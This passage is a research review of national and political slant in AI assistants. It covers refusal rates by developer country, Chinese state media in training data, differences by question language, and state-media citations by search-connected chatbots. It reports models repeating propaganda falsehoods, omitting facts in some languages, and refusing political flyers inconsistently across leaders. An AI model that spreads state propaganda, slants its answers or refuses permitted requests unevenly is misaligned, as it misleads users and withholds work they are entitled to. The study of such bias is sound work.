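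A developer's country most clearly affects what its model refuses to discuss. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared Chinese models with models from elsewhere on 145 political questions and found that the Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology was not the only reason. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from CEIAS, a think tank on Asian affairs, gives the refusal rates from that study as 30% to 60% for Chinese models and 0% to 3% for Western ones. Chinese developers have legal duties that could explain much of this difference, but comparing outputs cannot show which refusals the law caused.

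### Why some studies find the opposite

The Euronews headline *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (July 2026) appeared to contradict much of this, because Western models that rate Xi and Vladimir Putin poorly would be expected to criticise them readily.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models, eight American and two Chinese, in English only. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust. The study compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The second group is only loosely "Western", since it includes Japan and Taiwan.

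The main result concerns requests to write a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests when the target was in a restrictive country and 14% when it was in a permissive one. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Developer country | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 16% | 59% |
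| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's gap on this measure is about as large as those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

The results were very different when the Oversight Board asked for opinions, such as whether a leader was doing a good job or deserved support. DeepSeek-V3 answered in favour of China's authorities in all 60 of its usable answers, DeepSeek-R1 in 84% of 56, and Grok 4 Fast in 2% of 60. Grok's rates for Chile and the United States were hardly any higher, however, so its low rate for China mostly reflects a general tendency to answer unfavourably.

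Llama 4 Maverick looks lenient towards authoritarian governments when judged by its refusals, but critical of them when asked whether to support them. It refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi. Yet whenever it answered the question of whether to support the authorities in restrictive countries, it said no, usually citing human rights. It also sometimes said that there were no good reasons to protest against those authorities.

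Concern for the user's safety may explain some of the refusals. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% of the answers came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. The Oversight Board points out that its queries came from Australia, where such a flyer is legal, but the request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably have assumed that the user was there. Concern for safety would not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it could not make flyers against any political leader, but made them every time against Donald Trump and King Charles.

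Tests of foreign policy seem to conflict in the same way. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting Data* (2026) had four models vote on the texts of 5,555 UN General Assembly resolutions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini voted more like Russia than like any other permanent member of the Security Council, and DeepSeek voted most like France. Yet in *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave a policy a much lower score when told that China or Russia endorsed it. Gemini gave the same policies an average score of 85.0 with American endorsement and 36.2 with Russian endorsement.

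These results are compatible because a model can agree with the text of a resolution that Russia supported and still rate a policy lower when Russia's name is attached to it. Many UN resolutions contain broad principles on aid, development or self-determination that the models tend to approve of, but the United States votes against them as part of a larger package. The label "pro-Russian" describes neither result well unless it is reported with the question that produced the result.

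### What a user gains by switching models

Switching to another country's model helps most when the first developer's government is a party to the dispute. A model built outside China is less likely to refuse a request about Tibet or the treatment of Uyghurs, and a Chinese model is likely to write more critically about American influence in Latin America than an American one. For other requests, the particular model may matter more than the country. Google makes both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but only Pro refused to write criticism of restrictive governments.

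However, a foreign model is not a reliable source for its country's perspective. The answers from Rakuten's model did not argue Japan's case on the Liancourt Rocks, and the Chinese models' English answers were more critical than favourable about China. A user who wants to know the Japanese government's position would do better to ask for it by name. For a user who reads Chinese, changing the language would also make a bigger difference on China-related issues than changing the model. In Lim and Röttger's data, switching from English to Chinese moved the balance by an average of 34 points.

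Asking a second model is also a weaker check than it seems, because two models that agree may share the same slant, even if one is American and the other Chinese. Amayuelas and colleagues could use the average of ten models to partly predict how the eleventh's neutral position would vary across languages and topics (a correlation of 0.61).

Nearly all of these studies score stance, favourability or refusals. None of them lists the claims, parties and sources a full answer could include and then checks which ones each country's models leave out.

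## How does the geography of training data shape the answers?

An assistant that doesn't search the web can draw only on what it learned in training. Chupilkin suspected but could not confirm that training text explained the differences between languages. Waight and colleagues traced the link from Chinese government scripts to the answers of commercial models.

Much training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers draw on, held more than 250 billion pages by February 2024. English dominates training data. The developers of the leading commercial models keep their exact mix secret, so outsiders can't say what share of the text comes from Turkey or Sudan.

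Researchers can examine open collections of training data. One of them, CulturaX, is a cleaned version of Common Crawl with text in 167 languages. Its Chinese part contains about 189 million documents, of which 1.65% come from two official Chinese web domains and 0.04% from Chinese Wikipedia.

State outlets often publish their articles for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers, and some, such as the *New York Times*, have sued AI companies for using their work. So a program that collects free pages will tend to pick up more of a government's account than of its critics'.

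### From state media to a model's answers

Waight and colleagues ran six studies, which provide different kinds of evidence.

| What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Searched CulturaX for text from Chinese state-coordinated media | Description of one open collection |
| Tested whether commercial models could complete phrases from that text | Indirect evidence about secret training data |
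| Trained a small model on that text and compared its answers | Experiment on training text |
| Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Experiment on query language |
| Did the same with questions from real users | Experiment on query language |
| Compared answers about 37 countries with their media freedom | Correlation |

Only the small-model experiment changed a model's training data. The Chinese–English comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason.

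State-coordinated media is news text that a government writes, scripts or directs, wherever it is republished. The researchers used two collections of it, 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had linked to central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They counted a CulturaX document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two assistants checked pairs just above the threshold by hand and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

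About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. The share for documents about football and the weather was close to the overall rate.

The matches with state text outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but that ratio overstates the state's share. It counts state text wherever it appeared but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site, although other sites copy Wikipedia too. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is still large but a fairer comparison.

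Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who removed all those sites would keep most of the matching documents. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matches shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it whole, partly because official phrasing has spread across the Chinese web.

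To test whether commercial models had learned from state-coordinated media, the researchers gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of that media. The GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had very probably seen the phrases in training, but the test can't show how much state text they had seen or how it affected their answers.

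The experiment on training text used Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. Waight and colleagues trained three copies of it further, each on a different kind of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
- ordinary web documents, with the matches to state-coordinated media taken out

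All the copies then went through the same post-training in English and answered 144 questions about China. A model judge compared their answers with those of a Llama that had received only the post-training. When the question was in Chinese, the judge picked the answer from the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles as more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the training had changed nothing. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

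The differences can be large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents both said that it was. The copy trained on the same number of scripted articles said that China was a democracy whose socialist system reflected "people's democracy".

The scripted articles also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean. Models process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, and these languages share some of their tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles. English answers also changed slightly. If larger models behave the same way, someone who asks in Japanese could get an answer influenced by Chinese state media.

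One of *Nature*'s reviewers objected that commercial models learn from a vast mixture of sources, while this one was trained on a concentrated set of propaganda. The researchers replied that they had also tested other kinds of text, and that post-training came after the propaganda. Testing other text does little to answer the objection, because the copy trained on scripted articles was given nothing else in its extra training. The researchers also acknowledge that text a model sees late in training probably influences it more. The experiment shows that state text can change a model's answers, and a repeat with Llama 3.1 had a similar result, but a test with 6,400 documents can't show how much text it would take to change ChatGPT's answers.

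For commercial models, the researchers could change only the question. They asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that both in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each question had been asked in, judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

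Larger models showed a bigger gap. When a model judge replaced the assistants, the figure rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The gap also appeared with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

To look beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, including Turkey and Vietnam, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Each country's own media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. The researchers asked models about each country, its institutions and its leaders in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index. The less free the press, the more the answers in the national language favoured the government.

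The pattern mostly disappeared when the questions in those languages were about the United States or China, so answers in the languages of countries with a less free press are not simply more positive about every government. But these countries also differ in wealth, how much text their language has online and how popular their governments are, and a correlation cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of press freedom.

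The original audits used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3. Messing, who co-wrote the study, has since described a rerun on current models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, so press freedom alone could account for about 79% of the variation between countries. Every current model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

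The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases. They completed more of the ordinary web phrases too, as one would expect of larger models. The higher rates strengthen the evidence that state text is in the training data, but they don't show that it has become more influential.

### When a war leaves little text

Gaps in the training text can also shape an answer. Censorship removes criticism before anyone can collect it, an effect Waight and colleagues did not measure directly. Other gaps exist because few people wrote about an event, at least in a language with much text online.

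Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared recorded conflict with English-language news coverage in 22 countries between January 2020 and February 2026. The conflict records came from ACLED, a database of political violence and protests. For each country, Nemkova calculated:

> attention ratio = average number of news articles per month ÷ average number of conflict events per month

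| Country | Articles per conflict event |
|---|---|
| Myanmar | 0.29 |
| South Sudan | 1.02 |
| Ukraine | 4.21 |
| Lebanon | 6.51 |
| Iran | 12.12 |
| Israel | 63.9 |

The highest ratio of articles to recorded events was 224 times the lowest. The seven countries with the lowest ratios were Myanmar, Yemen and five countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Ukraine had the most articles, 1.1 million, but its ratio was moderate because it also had the most recorded events.

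The highest and lowest ratios are less certain than they look. Nemkova counts Israel and Palestine separately, so an article about the war in Gaza that the news database assigned to Israel would raise Israel's ratio without adding to its events. ACLED relies partly on news reports and probably misses events in places with few journalists, so the true ratios there may be even lower.

A ratio of 0.29 means that at least 71% of the recorded events in Myanmar had no English article of their own. Suppose a user asks about an attack on a village there. The army, the parallel government that opposes it, a local ethnic armed group and the villagers may each have an account of what happened. A model can include all of these only if someone published each one and the text reached the training data. If the data contains only a short report quoting the army, the model has only that account. Instructing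 it to be balanced won't supply the others. It might respond only that the facts are unclear, or fill the gap with general information about the war.

In Steinert and Kazenwadel's airstrike study, GPT-3.5 often described a different attack when asked in Turkish about strikes whose death tolls the Turkish press had hardly reported.

A shortage of training text can also strengthen state media's influence. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be greatest in a language that has little training text and is spoken mostly in one country. If a government publishes 10,000 articles in a language with 100,000 documents online, it supplies a tenth of the text available to train a model in that language. The same 10,000 articles would be a tiny share of the text in English.

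Nemkova tested whether Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o could predict if deaths from conflict in a country would soon rise to more than 130% of their recent level. Llama predicted this escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from the four most-covered countries, and so missed five that occurred. A simple statistical model that used recent deaths and events, but not the country's name, outperformed both overall. The study did not test which perspectives the models included.

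Nemkova concludes that the language models sort countries into types instead of forecasting, and suspects that uneven coverage is the cause. The evidence for sorting is convincing, but the coverage explanation is doubtful. The results for individual countries imply that Llama also answered yes in all 30 cases from Israel, which had the most coverage per event, and in all 30 from Ukraine. In the main test, the models received only a country's name and a date, so they had little to base an answer on except the country's reputation. Giving them recent event counts made their predictions worse overall. Nemkova acknowledges that the study can't establish a cause without access to the training data.

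The coverage figures are therefore better evidence than the forecasts. They show that models have far less English text to learn from about some wars than about others. Nobody appears to have checked whether answers about the less-covered wars mention fewer of the parties, although they probably do.

### Could something else explain the gap?

Chinese text may favour China whoever writes it, because people tend to write warmly about their own country. The Llama experiment partly supports this, since ordinary Chinese web documents also made the model's answers more favourable to China. But those documents largely come from a censored web, so they don't show what people would write if they were free to criticise the government.

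The 37 countries offer a better test of whether affection for one's own country explains the gap. In those with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as the English ones, or slightly less so. If affection were the explanation, the gap should appear there too, in languages such as Swedish and Danish. People in less free countries might, however, think better of their governments for reasons other than the media. The press freedom index also covers more than state control, including the safety of journalists and the finances of news outlets, but results were similar when the researchers used other measures of censorship and media freedom.

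Post-training may also contribute to the slant. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, it moved most models towards their developer's home country or region. It can't explain the differences between the three Llama copies, which all had the same post-training, but it could matter a good deal in commercial models. When Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the scripted articles had a smaller effect on the answers. Plausibly, pretraining creates the slant and post-training in the same language removes some of it. If so, a developer that did most of its post-training in English would leave more of the slant in its Chinese answers.

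In Messing's comparison of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English, and its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". This could come from a larger share of Chinese text in its training data, from post-training that suits Chinese regulators, or from both. These causes are hard to separate from outside.

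Refusal rules could also distort the comparison if a model avoided a question in one language but answered it in the other. In the 37-country study, though, caution seems to have made the gap look smaller. The Claude models tended to avoid judging named leaders, and questions about those leaders produced much smaller differences than questions about countries and institutions. In the test with real users' questions, the researchers left out refusals and still found the gap.

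Speakers of two languages may also mean different things by the same question. Chinese officials use the word for democracy to include rule by the Communist Party on the people's behalf, so a model that calls China democratic in Chinese may be following local usage. Translating the answers afterwards doesn't fix this, because the model has already interpreted the question. However, Waight and colleagues used the same question templates for several countries. If words such as "dictator" or "democratic" were milder in Chinese, the answers about Britain and the United States should also have been more favourable in Chinese, but they showed no clear pattern. Several models did give more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which is more consistent with sympathetic coverage of those governments in Chinese state media than with a general difference in vocabulary.

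None of these alternatives explains all six results as well as state media does. But they make it hard to say how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from state media, and the researchers don't claim to know.

### English is not a neutral baseline

The comparisons between languages measure a difference:

> measured gap = lean in the other language − lean in English

A 20-point gap between the Chinese and English answers could arise in different ways. The Chinese answers might lean 20 points towards China's government while the English ones are fair, the English answers might lean 20 points against it while the Chinese ones are fair, or each might lean 10 points in those directions.

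English answers can lean against a government, as they did on China in Lim and Röttger's tests, but that alone doesn't make them biased, because some criticism is accurate. There are good grounds for the original Llama's description of China as an autocracy, and an answer halfway between that and the scripted model's "democracy" would be less accurate. A national perspective in English text is more likely to go unnoticed when it affects which events are covered. Some wars get 60 articles per event and others get fewer than one, partly because of English-language editors' judgments about what their readers care about.

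Waight and colleagues tested whether their result depended on using English as the baseline by repeating the 37-country comparison with Spanish and then Chinese as the baseline, using 30% of the questions. The link with press freedom held, except for Claude Sonnet when the baseline was Chinese, so a slant in English is unlikely to have produced the pattern. But each new baseline has its own slant, so the check does not show which language gives the fairest account.

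Changing the baseline also can't reveal a lean that all the languages share. A side study on childhood vaccines shows how large such a lean can be. The researchers asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age a child should receive particular vaccine doses, without naming a country. The models gave the American timing 65% to 78% of the time. Many countries use the same timing, but even where the local schedule differed, the models gave the American one in 51% to 69% of cases.

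A parent who asked in Japanese could therefore get the same American answer as one who asked in English, and comparing the two answers would show no gap. The same could happen with questions about a war. If a model's answers in every language started the story on the date American newspapers usually choose, or left out the same party, they would agree with one another but still follow one country's perspective. Detecting this requires comparing the answers with a standard from outside the models.

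## Which countries' sources do assistants find and cite on the web?

Suzgun and colleagues measured how much assistants depend on web search for recent events by switching it off for questions about the day's news from the United States and Canada. The assistants' accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Search results come from particular countries, so they can give an answer a national slant even if the model had none after training.

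### From a question to a list of links

Suppose someone asks in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. A search-connected assistant goes through roughly these steps:

1. The model writes one or more search queries, in Hindi, in English or in both.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages.
3. The assistant tries to open some of the pages. Some sites turn it away or show only a few lines to non-subscribers.
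4. The model reads the text it obtained and writes an answer.
5. The assistant attaches links to some of the pages, usually fewer than the search returned.

Suzgun and colleagues asked a question like this, based on a BBC Hindi article that put the share at 7%. One chatbot answered 10%, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an account by two of the researchers. It had correctly read an English-language industry website that gave 10–12%, but the question was about the BBC Hindi article.

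A country's sources can drop out at any of these steps. A query in English will mostly match pages in English. A search engine can't rank Hindi pages it hasn't indexed, and different assistants use different engines. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank in Washington, reports that Claude searches with Brave and Gemini with Google's index, while ChatGPT has used both Bing and Google. Engines also adjust their results to the user's location. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their questions from American servers, so a user in Delhi asking the same questions might have got more Indian pages.

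Many publishers also use a file called robots.txt to ask particular AI companies' programs to stay away from their websites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites that had one, 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI program from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Some of those programs only collect training text, so the 60% overstates how many sites an assistant can't open when it answers a question. But FDD cites a survey by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked the programs that fetch pages for answers.

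State outlets, which are usually free to read, then face less competition for a place in the answer. FDD attributes most of the state media citations it found to this, though it did not directly compare open and closed outlets.

The links under an answer are an imperfect record of where it came from. In the February tests, Gemini 3 Flash gave an average of 4.0 links per answer and GPT-4o-mini gave 1.3, but neither number measures how many pages the model read. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries.

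### Six chatbots and six BBC services

For 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected articles from six regional services of BBC News, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The services have their own journalists and do not simply translate English articles. The researchers turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions and asked six chatbots each question, usually within a day of the article's publication.

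The chatbots answered 91.3% of the English questions correctly, between 88.9% and 90.0% of the French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish ones, and 79.3% of the Hindi ones. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. BBC Hindi publishes more local news, on which the chatbots did worse in every language, but Hindi scores were still lower when the researchers compared questions on the same topic. Users should expect lower accuracy than these scores in all languages, because the questions came with answer options, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points in a one-day check without them.

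Most errors came from the search. In 38.8% of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it found a page on the right subject with different details. It misread a correct page in only 3.3%.

The chatbots relied heavily on English pages. Nine of the ten sites they cited most were mainly in English, and the tenth was Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency. English Wikipedia was the most cited site overall and was among the top three for five of the six services. For questions in Russian, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations, while RBC, the most cited Russian-language outlet, received 2.2%.

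Assistants that cite English pages can still be drawing on a country's own press. For Hindi questions, English Wikipedia was the most cited source, with 3.1% of citations, followed by three Indian outlets, Hindustan Times (2.5%), Aaj Tak (2.2%) and India Today (2.1%). Only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi, but together the three received more than twice as many citations as English Wikipedia. The chatbots clearly favored English over Hindi sources, but the evidence that they favored foreign sources over Indian ones is weaker. Even so, an Indian newspaper's English coverage for a national audience may differ from a Hindi reporter's account of events in a village.

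Although every question came from a BBC article, most of the chatbots hardly ever cited the BBC:

| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | 0.0% |

The BBC asks AI programs not to access its site and has threatened to sue companies that copy its articles without permission. A chatbot whose developer respects that request has to get the same facts elsewhere, and Suzgun and colleagues suspect that Grok's developer is less strict about respecting it. Gemini's links pass through a Google address that hides the destination, so Gemini's true rates may be higher.

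The chatbots also differed in which countries' outlets they tended to cite. For Arabic questions, GPT-4o-mini cited Qatar's Al Jazeera about eight times a day across 25 questions. Most of its other citations of Arab-region news went to two Egyptian newspapers and the Arabic service of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. For Russian questions, Claude often cited Zerkalo, an independent Belarusian outlet.

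### How often do assistants cite state media?

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has done the largest count of how often AI assistants cite state media. Propastop, an Estonian blog that tracks propaganda, summarises the study in *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026). The researchers asked Claude, Gemini, Google's AI search and OpenAI's search service 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary election of October 2026, in Latvian, Russian and English. Some concerned disputes between Latvia and Russia, such as those over history and the rights of Russian speakers. The researchers repeated the questions over ten weeks, collected 18,263 answers and counted those that cited a source owned or influenced by a state they class as hostile.

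In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* asked several models the same questions in different languages, mostly about elections and Russian influence, and saved the lists of links that searches returned. It then compared each Russian answer with the English answer from the same model in the same round.

| Study | Subject | Russian | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO centre | Latvia's election | 34.6% | English 9.8%, Latvian 4% |
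| NATO centre | Sweden's election | 20.9% | Swedish 0.1%, Arabic and Somali under 1% |
| Policy Genome | Elections and politics in several countries | 14.3% (14 of 98) | English 0% (0 of 98) |

The rows use different definitions, so figures can only be compared within a row. In all three, Russian questions brought up far more of these sources. In the Swedish results, Arabic and Somali answers hardly ever cited such sources, which suggests that the cause is particular to Russian and not a general weakness in minority languages.

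Policy Genome's figures are based on returned links, which don't prove that the model opened or used the pages. Some of the saved lists are incomplete, so 14 is a minimum and the zero means only that none appeared in the lists. The searches ran through OpenRouter, a service for developers, rather than the companies' own apps. Mistral's model accounted for half of the 14 cases.

In other languages the differences are small. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the 300 answers. The rate was lowest in French and German, at 9 of 60 answers each, and was 12 of 60 in both Spanish and Italian.

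The wording of the question mattered more. Assistants cited Russian state sources 11% of the time for neutral questions, 18% for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% for requests for evidence to support such a view. Someone who asks for examples of Ukrainian war crimes is asking for material that Russian outlets publish in quantity, so part of this rise is expected. The topic also mattered. Nearly a quarter of answers about Ukraine's military recruitment cited these sources, while answers about refugees cited them least.

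The companies' own choices also have a large effect. In the Latvian study, 57.5% of Gemini's Russian answers cited a source linked to a hostile state, compared with 41.4% of Claude's, 20% of those from Google's AI search and 16.8% of those from OpenAI's. All four could search the same web. Gemini's rate was almost three times that of Google's AI search, even though both belong to Google. Shortly before the election, Claude almost stopped citing the Russian state outlets Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, which suggests that someone changed a filter or a ranking.

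Much of the public worry has been about the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state content in bulk, perhaps to reach AI models. The network accounted for only 1% of the citations of hostile sources in the Latvian study and for two links in Maristany de las Casas's. Assistants cited openly Russian institutions, such as the foreign ministry, much more often. The most cited source in the Latvian study was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet that operates in Latvia and, in the researchers' judgement, follows the Kremlin's account. Sorting sources only by country would count bb.lv as Latvian and so put it on the wrong side of the dispute.

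People also disagree about which outlets count as state media. FDD put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2025 and reported "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of the responses. It counts Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government mainly funds, as state-aligned, but not the BBC, because it says the BBC has editorial freedom. Al Jazeera alone appeared in responses to 52% of the questions, so readers who regard it as a serious news organisation will find the 57% far too high. The counts for individual outlets are more useful. Anadolu appeared in responses to 37% of the questions on Gaza, and China Daily, which the Chinese Communist Party owns, in responses to 20% of those on Taiwan.

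FDD asked its questions in the ordinary chat apps, then repeated some through developer interfaces. There, the share of Gaza questions with answers citing Al Jazeera fell from 70% to 45%, and Anadolu's citations on neutral Gaza questions fell from 14 to 2. FDD could not explain the gap. Audits that use developer interfaces may therefore poorly estimate what ordinary users see.

### When does a state source lead to a false answer?

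An assistant can cite a state outlet and still be right. Propastop reports that answers to checkable questions in the Latvian study were mostly accurate. Claude, for example, described Latvia's electoral system correctly using Russia's Central Election Commission as a source, which was an odd choice because Latvia's own authorities publish the same information.

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, directly tested whether six chatbots would repeat falsehoods. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their supporters since December 2025 and wrote two English questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the premise. Across the 30 questions, the chatbots rebutted the false story about three-quarters of the time.

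The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, although overall they still rebutted most of the false stories. Google's summaries usually succeeded and Microsoft Bing's usually failed, though Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions. NPR also compared the chatbots and summaries with ordinary search results, counting a results page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Despite this generous standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots, though less often than the summaries. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" summaries contained useful context and links.

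The chatbots cited state media about as often as the search engines listed it, so most of their advantage probably came from how they used the pages. Bad sources may still make answers somewhat worse, since Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

For the NewsGuard report *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. In reply to ordinary questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot said it found no credible evidence, but when asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. The chatbots also cited Russia's Sputnik nine times in Mandarin and never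 in English.

The gap amounts to about 20 answers out of 220 in each language, all about the same ten claims. Three of the chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, did worse in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the overall gap to the sources available in Mandarin. The citations fit that explanation, but state media in the training text could also have contributed.

Assistants seem more vulnerable when there is little other reporting. The chatbots repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West, and Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover Taiwan's local news. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. That figure applies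 to subjects on which a search finds almost nothing else, so it doesn't estimate how often the two models mislead people in general.

A model can use the same source differently from one answer to the next. Policy Genome's *Case* (2026) follows one Russian question, whether Armenia's 2026 election had denied voters a real choice. In two rounds, Mistral's search returned the same article from a Russian site under EU sanctions. In one round, Mistral repeated the article's arguments in the same order and concluded that voters had largely lacked a full choice. In the next, it answered that voters did have a real choice, cited international observers, and attributed the article's arguments to "some analysts". The later answer is much better, though it would have been more informative if it had named the site.

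### Accurate answers from too few countries

An answer can be free of falsehoods and still rely on too few countries. Suppose an assistant is asked about the Liancourt Rocks, reads only Japanese pages, and writes an accurate paragraph that follows Tokyo's case. A test like NPR's would find nothing wrong with it. An assistant can also cite outlets from ten countries and repeat a false claim from one of them.

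Blocking every Russian state site would remove many false claims, but it would also remove the foreign ministry's site, which is the best source for what the Russian government says. An assistant would then have to rely on other countries' reports for the government's position. Labeling such sites would at least warn readers, but in the Latvian study only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most-used hostile state media identified them as such.

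Policy Genome found the clearest example of an omission when it asked about Russian interference in France's presidential elections with web search switched on. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned attacks on likely candidates for 2027 in English, Russian and German, but left them out of all three of its French answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 made similar omissions. The French answers did describe Russian interference, so their stance was much the same, but French readers missed the most recent developments. This may be partly because the question named no election year. It probably isn't due to a shortage of French reporting, since the targets were French politicians.

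Policy Genome found no meaningful difference between languages for any of seven models on two questions about American elections, whether the president can cancel the 2026 congressional elections and whether non-citizens vote in large enough numbers to change a federal result. Web search was off for both questions, so the result doesn't show whether searches in different languages would have returned pages from the same countries.

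Few researchers have counted all the outlets an assistant cites and sorted them by country. The Latin American comparison of search engines and language models came closest. The audits of state media count only the outlets on their lists, so an answer about Sudan that cited three American newspapers and no Sudanese source would pass.

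## How can the selection of facts and sources be audited?

Counting how often an assistant cites state media shows which outlets it used. To see what an answer left out, an auditor also needs a perspective inventory, a list of the claims and parties a full answer could include. The auditor should write it before looking at any answers.

Media researchers have the same difficulty with newspapers and television. Anyone can look up the stories an editor ran, but there is no record of the ones the editor passed over. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* calls this the problem of the "unobserved population". The political scientist Tim Groeling avoided it by studying presidential approval polls, whose results television networks could air or withhold.

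### What a neutral tone can hide

People who rate news outlets seem to notice bias in how outlets report events more than bias in which events they choose to report. For *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda*, Galeazzi, Peruzzi and colleagues collected six years of Italian news about vaccines. They sorted the articles by whether the event was good or bad news for vaccination, and separately by whether the account favoured vaccines. Independent ratings of the outlets' reliability largely matched the slant of the accounts but were a poorer guide to which events each outlet selected.

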